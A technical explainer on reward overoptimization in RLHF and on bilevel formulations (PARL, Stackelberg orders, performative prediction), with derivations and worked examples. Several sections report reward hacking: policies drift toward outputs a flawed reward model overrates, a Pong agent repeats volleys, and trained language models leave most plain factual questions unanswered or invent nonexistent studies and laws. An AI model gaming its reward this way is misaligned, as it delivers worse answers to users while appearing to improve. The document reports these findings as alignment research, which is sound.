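# Bilevel formulations of learning from human feedback: training the reward model with the policy's response in view

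## What goes wrong when the reward model is trained before the policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and mark the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any output, to those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning to train the system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. The policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt for a language model, or over actions for a robot or game-playing program. Early work applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

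Engineers usually finish the reward model and freeze it before training the policy. Bilevel formulations treat the two steps as one nested problem, in which the reward model is trained to account for how the policy will change in response. This takes considerably more work, and the case for it rests on a specific failure of the usual procedure.

### The sequential pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the sequential pipeline for language models in three steps. Their task was summarizing Reddit posts, and their starting model had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. They sampled summaries and paid labelers to pick the better of two, trained a reward model on the picks, and then optimized the policy against that reward model.

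The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model assumes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of 1 point means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss,

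loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and the average E runs over the collected comparisons. A reward model that puts the preferred response 3 points ahead pays a loss of 0.05 on that pair; one that puts it 3 points behind pays 3.05.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so comparisons can never determine the absolute level of the reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The average is more important here because it covers only the responses in the dataset and does not include the policy that the next step will produce.

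In that next step the policy maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the responses y now come from the policy π itself. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

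The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference rarely produces. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason shows that they already foresaw problems when the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

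The pipeline does work. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

### What the optimum does with an error

The policy's problem has an exact solution. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state it as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

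where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by an exponential in its score.

Take one prompt with three possible responses. A is a good answer with a true reward of 1, and B is a mediocre one at 0. C is bad, at −1, but it has some surface feature (confident invented detail, say) that goes with quality elsewhere in the data, and the reward model gives it 3. On A and B the reward model is exactly right. The reference policy writes A half the time, B 49% of the time and C once in a hundred. The formula then gives:

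| Policy | A | B | C | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0 |
| β = 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.92 | −0.04 | 1.74 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 2.97 | −0.97 | 4.45 |

A little optimization helps because it mostly moves probability from B to A. With a still weaker penalty, C comes to dominate. The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises at first, then falls far below its starting value. This happens because an error of ε in a response's score multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by exp(ε/β). C's error is 4, which makes C about 55 times too likely relative to A at β = 1, and about 3,000 times at β = 0.5.

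How could a reward model get C so wrong? If labelers compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, C turns up in about one pair out of fifty, so a mistake about C costs very little in the training loss. At β = 0.5, C is half of everything the reward model has to score. (With only three responses, a few hundred comparisons would put this right. Real responses run to hundreds of words, and C stands for an enormous number of rare ones, most of which appear in no comparison at all.)

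### One failure, two descriptions

The reward model is trained on one distribution of responses but then has to score another, which the optimized policy produces. This distribution mismatch causes overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality it stands for stalls or falls. In the table, the column for C shows the mismatch, and the two reward columns show the overoptimization.

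Christiano and colleagues ran into both problems on the Atari game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons gathered early on, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The early comparisons had captured only part of good play. Stiennon and colleagues saw the curve from the table in human judgments. They optimized a series of policies to different degrees against an early reward model and had labelers rate the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization the ratings fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

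The standard check on a reward model before freezing it is accuracy on held-out comparisons, but these come from the old distribution too. Accuracy also ignores the size of the scores, which affects the optimal policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies. In the example above, a reward model that scored C at 1.1 instead of 3 would rank the three responses in the same (wrong) order, but at β = 0.5 the policy would write C 2% of the time instead of 49%. Changing the reward to fix one problem can also cause others. In their experiment, adding a length penalty to the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right.

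Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the wider problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict its environment and then uses the predictions to plan. The most accurate predictor may not lead to the best plans. In RLHF, engineers train the reward model to agree with comparisons, train the policy to score higher under the reward model, and evaluate the result by a third measure. Progress on one of these objectives does not guarantee progress on the others.

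### The 2022 measurements

Tracing the curve in detail takes far more human judgments than anyone wants to pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, known as the gold reward, as the true measure of human preference. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

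They did so in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

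Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Later accounts sometimes omit the logarithm from the reinforcement learning formula, as Raheja and Pochhi do when they print the parabola for both methods. Gao and colleagues warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

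Proxies improved smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods.

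The finding about the KL penalty is a problem for the pipeline. Raising the penalty made the policy stop closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. According to the paper, this result could depend heavily on its training settings.

They also asked whether ordinary noise could explain the curves. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random error. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for positive errors, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy. Under their assumptions the gold score still always rises, but the measured curves turn down. They attributed the downturn mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution, and gave the example of length, where longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at some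 point beyond it. This explanation connects the two descriptions of the failure, but it is an interpretation, since no experiment in the study separated mismatch from other causes, and noise would cause some of the shortfall even without mismatch.

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the closed-form solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, so that the policy can be fitted directly to comparisons. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits such methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

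### The same gap in 2026

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2022, but the gap between proxy and gold reward remains. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models from the same two families, with a KL penalty throughout. They used the average of two much larger reward models as the gold reward. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one run, that share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

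The gold reward flattened out instead of collapsing, which the authors attribute to the KL penalty. But the flat average hid specific failures. Each policy had moved toward behavior that its own reward model scored too highly. Policies trained against the Llama proxy left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The starting models had left 10% and 21% unanswered. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The starting models already did so in 83% and 95%, so training mostly preserved an existing fault.

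### Retraining, and looking ahead

The usual remedy is iterated RLHF, which repeats the sequential pipeline with new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learned from the initial model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so it can be badly calibrated on the better outputs that come later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) proposed the procedure for a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it as a loop in which the previous round's policy produces two responses per prompt and labelers (or a gold reward model) compare them. Engineers then train a fresh reward model on the new comparisons, with or without the old ones, and optimize a policy against it, starting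 from either the original model or a later one. Each round corrects the reward model on the previous policy's outputs but doesn't account for how the next policy's outputs will differ.

Making that allowance turns training into a bilevel problem, which is an optimization problem with a second one inside it as a constraint:

choose u to minimize F(u, v(u)), where v(u) is the v that minimizes G(u, v).

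F belongs to the upper level and G to the lower level. In game theory, this structure is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, anticipating that a follower will see the move and make the best reply.

A café owner who sets the price of coffee is a leader, and the customers are followers. Suppose a cup costs $1 to make and customers buy 220 − 40p cups a day at a price of p dollars. At $3, the owner sells 100 cups and makes a profit of $200. An owner who assumes sales will stay at 100 cups would expect to make $400 by charging $5, but customers would buy only 20 cups at that price, and the profit would be $80. An owner who anticipates how customers will respond to the price maximizes (p − 1)(220 − 40p), charges $3.25 and makes $202.50.

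The sequential pipeline already has the lower level of a bilevel problem, since the closed-form solution gives the policy's best response to any reward model. But its upper level ignores that response, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on what the policy later does. Bilevel formulations include the response in the objective. In some, such as PARL, the reward model leads and the policy follows; in others, the roles are swapped. Iterated RLHF also brings the policy's response into the reward model's training, but only after the policy has responded, and it requires new labels. The question is therefore whether anticipating the response reduces overoptimization and distribution mismatch compared with the sequential pipeline, and whether it still does when that pipeline is run repeatedly on fresh comparisons.

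## How does a bilevel formulation tie the reward model to the policy?

The most direct way to account for the policy's response when training the reward model is to change which comparisons the training loss averages over. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) score a reward model on comparisons of outputs from a policy trained with that same reward model. They describe this as the first bilevel formulation of RLHF.

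### The two levels

PARL comes from robotics, so it uses trajectories where a language model would have responses. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states s and actions a, such as a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. The reward model r_ν has parameters ν and scores each action in each state. The policy π_θ has parameters θ.

Lower level: θ*(ν) is the θ that maximizes V(ν, θ) = E[ Σ_h γ^h r_ν(s_h, a_h) ]

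Upper level: choose ν to maximize G(ν) = E[ log σ( R_ν(τ_w) − R_ν(τ_l) ) ], where both trajectories come from the policy π_θ*(ν)

The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning. Given any reward parameters ν, it returns the policy that collects the most reward over the steps h, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. PARL has no KL penalty here, but most later formulations add one or something like it. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so V is the mean score.

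The upper level is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign flipped, so higher is better. R_ν(τ) is the sum of the scores along a trajectory, τ_w is the trajectory the labeler preferred, and τ_l is the other. The reward parameters set the scores, as in ordinary reward modeling, but through θ*(ν) they also determine which trajectories the labelers see.

### What the usual procedures hold fixed

The sequential pipeline, iterated RLHF and PARL can all use the same log-likelihood. They differ in where the pairs come from:

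| Procedure | Source of the pairs when fitting ν |
|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | the reference policy |
| Iterated RLHF, round t + 1 | π_θ*(ν_t), the policy trained on the previous round's reward model |
| PARL | π_θ*(ν), the policy that the reward model being fitted would itself produce |

In the first two rows, the data stay fixed while ν changes. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that iterated RLHF fits its reward model to an incorrect objective, because the comparison data depend on the reward parameters but the fitting step treats the data as fixed.

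If the loop converges, so that a new round returns the same ν, the final reward model has been fitted to exactly the pairs its own policy produces. But the loop never computes how those pairs would change if ν changed. It can therefore stop at a reward model that looks best on its current data, even though another ν would do better on the pairs produced by the policy it induces.

The same feature sets PARL apart from most earlier work on bilevel optimization. In hyperparameter tuning, for example, the upper level picks a setting such as the strength of a regularizer, the lower level trains a model with it, and the upper level measures the model's error on a validation set. The validation set is the same for every setting. In PARL, the lower-level solution generates the data used for the upper-level evaluation, which adds a term to the gradient.

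### Deriving the hypergradient

To improve ν by gradient ascent, one needs the hypergradient, meaning the gradient of G that includes how the lower-level solution changes. Write ℓ_ν for the log-likelihood of one labeled pair and p_ν for the probability that this pair, with this label, turns up. Then

G(ν) = Σ p_ν(pair) · ℓ_ν(pair),

summed over all possible labeled pairs. Both factors depend on ν, so the product rule gives two sums. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the second one back into an average:

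∇G(ν) = E[ ∇_ν ℓ_ν ] + E[ ℓ_ν · ∇_ν log p_ν ].

The first average is the ordinary fitting term. For a single pair it works out to

( 1 − σ( R_ν(τ_w) − R_ν(τ_l) ) ) · ( ∇_ν R_ν(τ_w) − ∇_ν R_ν(τ_l) ),

which raises the preferred trajectory's score and lowers the other's. The bracket in front is the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong answer, so confident mistakes produce large corrections. The sequential pipeline and iterated RLHF compute this term and stop.

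The second average, the policy-response term, multiplies each pair's log-likelihood by the rate at which the pair becomes more common as ν changes. Log-likelihoods are never positive, and they are very negative for pairs the reward model predicts badly. G therefore rises when a change in ν makes the trained policy produce fewer of those pairs.

To compute the term one has to know how p_ν depends on ν. The probability of a labeled pair is a product of three kinds of factor: the environment's transitions, the labeler's choice between the two trajectories, and the policy's action probabilities. Changing the reward parameters affects neither the physics nor the labeler, so only the policy's factors survive the derivative. What remains is a sum over every step of both trajectories of

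∇_ν log π_θ*(ν)(a_h | s_h) = ∇_ν θ*(ν) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_h | s_h), with the last factor evaluated at θ = θ*(ν).

That last factor is standard in reinforcement learning and gives the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make an action more likely. The unfamiliar factor, ∇_ν θ*(ν), is a matrix that shows how much each parameter of the fully trained policy shifts when each reward parameter changes slightly.

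There is usually no formula for θ*(ν) to differentiate. But θ*(ν) is a maximum, so the slope of V in θ is zero there:

∇_θ V(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0.

This holds for every ν, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ν must be zero as well. Changing ν affects the slope directly and also through θ*:

∇²_νθ V + ∇_ν θ*(ν) · ∇²_θ V = 0.

Solving for the unknown matrix gives the implicit-function formula,

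∇_ν θ*(ν) = − ∇²_νθ V · [ ∇²_θ V ]⁻¹.

The mixed derivative ∇²_νθ V measures how a change in the reward changes the slope of the policy's objective at the old optimum. For one-step tasks, it is the covariance between how much a reward parameter raises a response's score and how much a policy parameter raises that response's probability. If the two are uncorrelated, the policy doesn't move. The Hessian ∇²_θ V, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the objective curves at its peak. Its inverse converts the change in slope into a shift in the policy, so the same change in slope moves the policy further when the peak is flatter.

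An example with scalar ν and θ confirms the signs. Let V = νθ − cθ²/2 with c > 0. The maximum over θ is at θ* = ν/c, so the derivative of θ* with respect to ν should be 1/c. The mixed derivative of V is 1 and its second derivative in θ is −c, so the formula gives −1 · (−c)⁻¹ = 1/c.

Put together, the hypergradient is

∇G(ν) = E[ ∇_ν ℓ_ν ] − E[ ℓ_ν · Σ ∇²_νθ V [ ∇²_θ V ]⁻¹ ∇_θ log π_θ(a_h | s_h) ],

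with the sum running over the steps of both trajectories. All of it can come from labeled pairs sampled from the current trained policy, so nobody has to label the outputs of hypothetical policies. That convenience also limits how far ahead PARL can look. The policy-response term describes the policy's reaction to a very small change in the reward, and says little about where the policy will go after a large one.

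The Hessian is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a policy with a billion parameters, which is why many later algorithms are designed to avoid it.

### The two terms in numbers

A KL penalty in the lower level removes the need for the implicit-function formula, at least for a policy flexible enough to reach the exact optimum. The best policy is then the closed-form solution, and differentiating its logarithm gives

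∇_ν log π(y|x) = (1/β) · ( ∇_ν r_ν(x, y) − E[ ∇_ν r_ν(x, y′) ] ),

where the average runs over responses y′ from the same policy. A response becomes more likely when its own score rises faster than the average score. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, do the same for tasks with many steps, using a bonus for randomness (entropy) in place of the KL penalty. There, discounted sums of future reward gradients replace the two gradients in the bracket. The result is approximate when the policy can't represent the exact optimum.

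We can use this formula to compute both terms for the three-response example, in which A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1 but the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3. Suppose labelers choose according to the true rewards, and the reward model can adjust each score separately. The table gives the derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to C's score. A negative number means gradient ascent lowers the score, as it should.

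| β | C's share of the policy's responses | Fitting term, pairs from the reference policy | Fitting term, pairs from the trained policy | Policy-response term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.014 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.014 | −0.38 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | −0.014 | −0.03 | +0.15 |

The third column gives the correction available to the sequential pipeline, which is tiny because the reference policy almost never generates C. Iterated RLHF uses the fourth column, where fresh data alone make the correction about nine times larger at β = 1. PARL's objective uses the sum of the fourth and fifth columns, which more than doubles the correction again. This happens because the pairs the reward model gets wrong are those containing C, and lowering C's score makes them rarer.

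At β = 0.5 the extra term adds little. At β = 0.25 it has the wrong sign and outweighs the fitting term, so a step along the hypergradient would *raise* C's score. This happens because almost every pair is now C against C. The label on such a pair is equally likely to go either way, which lowers the likelihood less than the mistakes that come with mixing in some A. The calculus is correct, but the likelihood of the labels is a questionable objective once the reward model can influence which pairs people label.

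### When the policy's response has no derivative

The implicit-function formula applies only when there is a single best policy that changes smoothly with the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore assume that the lower level has a unique solution and that the eigenvalues of its Hessian stay away from zero. Without a penalty, the three-response example breaks this assumption. The best policy always writes C, whether C scores 3 or 2.9, so the policy-response term is zero. It stays zero until C's score drops below A's, when the policy jumps from always writing C to always writing A.

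Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, raise a more general objection. Standard derivations of the implicit gradient assume a strongly convex lower-level problem (for a maximization, an objective shaped like a single dome). Expected reward as a function of the policy doesn't have that shape, so they conclude that the implicit gradient isn't well defined for reinforcement learning. Their method replaces the lower-level constraint with a penalty on how far the policy falls short of the optimum.

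The objection is weaker when the lower level includes a regularizer. Shen and colleagues themselves prove that the best policy is then unique in problems with finitely many states and actions. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an entropy bonus for this reason. Since RLHF for language models nearly always includes a KL penalty, the objection is more serious for PARL as written than for the versions people would use on a chatbot.

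The KL penalty also makes it possible to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy, as Direct Preference Optimization does, which turns the two levels into a single problem in the policy alone. Shen and colleagues point out that this problem differs from Direct Preference Optimization only in that the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. Because the data still depend on the policy, the gradient still has two terms. SAIL, a 2024 method by Ding and colleagues for language models, builds on this reduction, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it from pairs to ranked lists.

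### PARL beyond preference labels

RLHF is only one case of PARL. The general upper level is

G(ν) = E[ U_ν(τ) ] + Z(ν),

where τ comes from the policy trained on ν, U is any utility that the designer cares about, and Z is a cost or prior on the design parameters themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues give three illustrations:

- A factory designer chooses where to put a workbench. A robot arm learns to carry parts there, and the designer wants the arm to use as little energy as possible.
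- A government sets income and consumption taxes. Households respond by choosing how much to work and buy, and the government's utility is social welfare.
- The designer of a maze can move the goal to a spot that a robot reaches more profitably, but pays for each step away from the original corner.

Reward shaping has the same bilevel structure. In the version Shen and colleagues describe, a task gives almost no reward until it is finished, so a designer creates a more informative reward for the policy to train on. The upper level then measures how well the resulting policy does on the original task.

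In all of these, the upper level evaluates the policy's behavior by a standard independent of the reward the policy was trained on. RLHF has no such standard, so PARL's RLHF case sets U to the log-likelihood of the preference labels and Z to zero. The upper level then measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between the policy's outputs. The reward model can predict those choices as well when both outputs are bad as when both are good.

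### Which side leads?

In PARL the reward designer leads and the policy follows. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reverse the roles:

choose θ to maximize E[ r_ν*(θ)(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), where ν*(θ) minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons that involve π_θ's responses.

In their version for pairs, one response comes from the policy and the other from the reference policy. The policy is now the leader and accounts for how its outputs will change the next reward model. They call this the natural order and credit it to STA-RLHF, a 2024 workshop paper by Makar-Limanov and colleagues. STA-RLHF solved the problem with nested gradient updates but did not derive the gradient in closed form.

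Swapping the leader and the follower changes the answer, as in any Stackelberg game. Suppose the café's customers moved first and credibly agreed to pay no more than $2 a cup. The owner's best reply would be to charge $2, sell 140 cups and make $140, compared with $202.50 when the owner sets the price first.

Each order describes a real part of RLHF. When engineers freeze a reward model and train a policy against it, the reward model comes first and the policy is trained in response. PARL addresses how to choose the reward model in this case. When engineers put a policy into use, collect comparisons of its outputs and retrain the reward model on them, the policy comes first. Gauthier and colleagues address how to choose that policy, given that retraining will follow. Iterated RLHF alternates between these two steps, so it has no true first mover. Gauthier and colleagues argue that their order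 is a good approximation when the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. PARL's order requires the policy to train nearly to convergence between reward model updates.

The same mathematics applies when the policy leads and the reward model responds. The policy's gradient gains a parameter-steering term because the policy's outputs change the retrained reward model, and the Hessian to invert is now that of the reward model's loss. The upper-level objective also changes, from predicting human choices accurately to achieving a high learned score. Overoptimization inflates that score, so a good outcome depends on how retraining changes it.

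Both orders have precedents outside RLHF. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behavior, and Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, write its classical form as a contest:

choose π to minimize the largest value, over reward functions f, of E_expert[ f ] − E_π[ f ].

The reward function is trained to separate the expert's behavior from the policy's, and the policy is trained to reduce the difference. The reward function is thus already trained on what the current policy does, but the two sides share one objective with opposite signs. Sikchi and colleagues gave each side its own objective, with a reward player that fits rankings of behavior and a policy player that maximizes the resulting reward. They built one algorithm with the policy as leader and another with the reward as leader, and report that the two have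 complementary strengths when the environment changes.

Some recent work uses the Stackelberg structure without pairing a policy with a reward model. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues) makes the policy the leader against a worst-case distribution of preferences, which protects it from errors in the labels. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, both players are policies. The first commits to a response, and the second sees it and tries to improve on it. Both papers share a name and some mathematics with PARL but address different problems, so evidence for their methods is weak evidence on whether a reward model should anticipate its policy.

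| Formulation | Leader | Follower | Upper-level objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, general form (Chakraborty and colleagues) | design parameters | policy | any utility of the policy's trajectories |
| PARL, RLHF case; also Shen and colleagues | reward model | policy | likelihood of labels on the policy's own outputs |
| SAIL | reward model | policy with KL penalty | the same likelihood, rewritten in terms of the policy |
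| Reward shaping (Shen and colleagues) | reshaped reward | policy | reward on the original task |
| STA-RLHF; Gauthier and colleagues | policy | retrained reward model | score under the retrained reward model |
| Chu and colleagues | policy | worst-case preference distribution | performance under those preferences |
| *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* | policy | second policy, which sees the first one's response | human preference against an adversary |

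## What should the reward model be judged on once the policy has responded?

PARL judges a reward model by how well it predicts people's choices between outputs of the policy trained on it. The sequential pipeline seems to lack this test on the responses the reward model will actually have to score. But the reward parameters also affect, through the policy, which pairs people compare, so the reward model's score may improve because the pairs have become easier to predict, even if the model has learned nothing more about people's preferences.

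At a minimum, the objective should reach its optimum when the learned reward equals the true one. Performative prediction theory helps explain why PARL's objective can fail this test while plain retraining passes it.

### Predictions that change their own data

Suppose a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher rate then makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, use this case to introduce models whose predictions change the data they face. They write D(ν) for the distribution of data that follows from using a model with parameters ν. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that data:

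PR(ν) = E[ ℓ(z; ν) ], where z comes from D(ν).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate judged on the data it would induce. A performatively stable model only has to be the best fit to the data it induces when that data is held fixed, so retraining on that data gives the same model back.

The paper illustrates the difference between the stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A signal X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The forecast influences the coin, so the real chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. Under squared error, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Set μ and ε to 0.2 and take X = +1. The stable model forecasts 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still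 lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable.

PARL's RLHF objective is the negative of a performative risk, where the loss ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss and D(ν) is the distribution of labeled pairs from the policy trained on ν. PARL's solution is therefore a performatively optimal point, while iterated RLHF, if it converges, converges to a performatively stable one.

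Work on performative prediction often treats the optimum as the goal. Zhao (2022) notes in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* that a stable point can lie arbitrarily far from the optimum, so retraining is not a reliable way to find the optimum. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that react to the policy, such as a recommender system whose users change with its recommendations. They call stable policies suboptimal and design an algorithm to reach the optimum. That makes sense in their setting, where the objective is the reward the policy actually collects. Lowering a reward model's prediction loss, however, is only a means to a good policy, so a lower loss is not automatically better.

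### Does retraining settle down?

Wolf and colleagues set out the link to iterated RLHF in an appendix. They treat each reward model as inducing a distribution over prompts and responses through the policy optimized against it. Refitting a performatively stable reward model on the outputs of a policy trained against it leaves the reward model unchanged. They conclude that such a reward model would not be overoptimized.

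Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point under three conditions, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates. The loss must be smooth, meaning its slope changes gradually. It must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Finally, the data must not react too strongly to the model. Moving the parameters by a distance d may move the data distribution by at most εd, measured by how far probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If ε times the smoothness constant is less than the minimum curvature, the distance to a unique stable point shrinks by a constant factor each round.

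Wolf and colleagues argue that iterated RLHF generally breaks the third condition, because small changes in the reward can greatly change the best policy. Convergence at the theorem's rate is therefore not guaranteed. A KL penalty limits the change in proportion to its strength, but their coefficient is only 0.0001. By the closed-form solution, a change of 0.001 in the gap between two responses' scores would then multiply the odds between them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The reinforcement learning algorithm they use, proximal policy optimization (PPO), stops well short of that optimum in practice, so the trained policy would change less. Strong convexity is also doubtful without a regularizer, because the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same when all scores shift by the same amount.

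Without these conditions, retraining can cycle. In an example that Farina and Perdomo take from the original paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

Farina and Perdomo get around this by randomizing over all the models that training has produced. If a learning algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight, the mixture of its successive models is approximately stable, however the data change in response. For suitable losses, retraining on all the data collected so far is one such algorithm. In iterated RLHF, that corresponds to keeping old comparisons. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to large neural networks, because they may not do nearly as well as the best fixed model.

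### Two responses and a known true reward

Even a stable point is useful only if it is a good reward model. A small example allows an exact comparison with PARL's optimum. The example is this reference's own calculation from the formulas above, and no published paper works through it.

A prompt has two possible responses, and the better one's true reward is 2 points higher. People therefore prefer it σ(2) = 88% of the time. The reference policy writes each response half the time, and β is 1. If the reward model puts the better response g points ahead, the trained policy writes it with probability p = σ(g). Labelers compare two responses that the policy writes independently, so a fraction m = 2p(1 − p) of the pairs contain both responses. On the others the two responses are identical, the label is a coin flip, and any reward model pays a loss of log 2. The bilevel loss is then

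L(g) = (1 − m) log 2 + m c(g), where c(g) = −σ(2) log σ(g) − σ(−2) log σ(−g).

| Learned gap g | Better response's share of the policy | Share of mixed pairs | Loss on mixed pairs | Bilevel loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 37% | 0.418 | 0.590 |
| 2 (true) | 88% | 21% | 0.365 | 0.624 |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 0.406 | 0.667 |

The true gap gives the best predictions on mixed pairs, which are the only informative ones. But the bilevel loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, where the policy writes the better response 75% of the time, compared with 88% at the true gap. The smaller gap gives worse predictions on mixed pairs but produces more of them, and even a poor prediction on a mixed pair has a lower loss than a coin flip.

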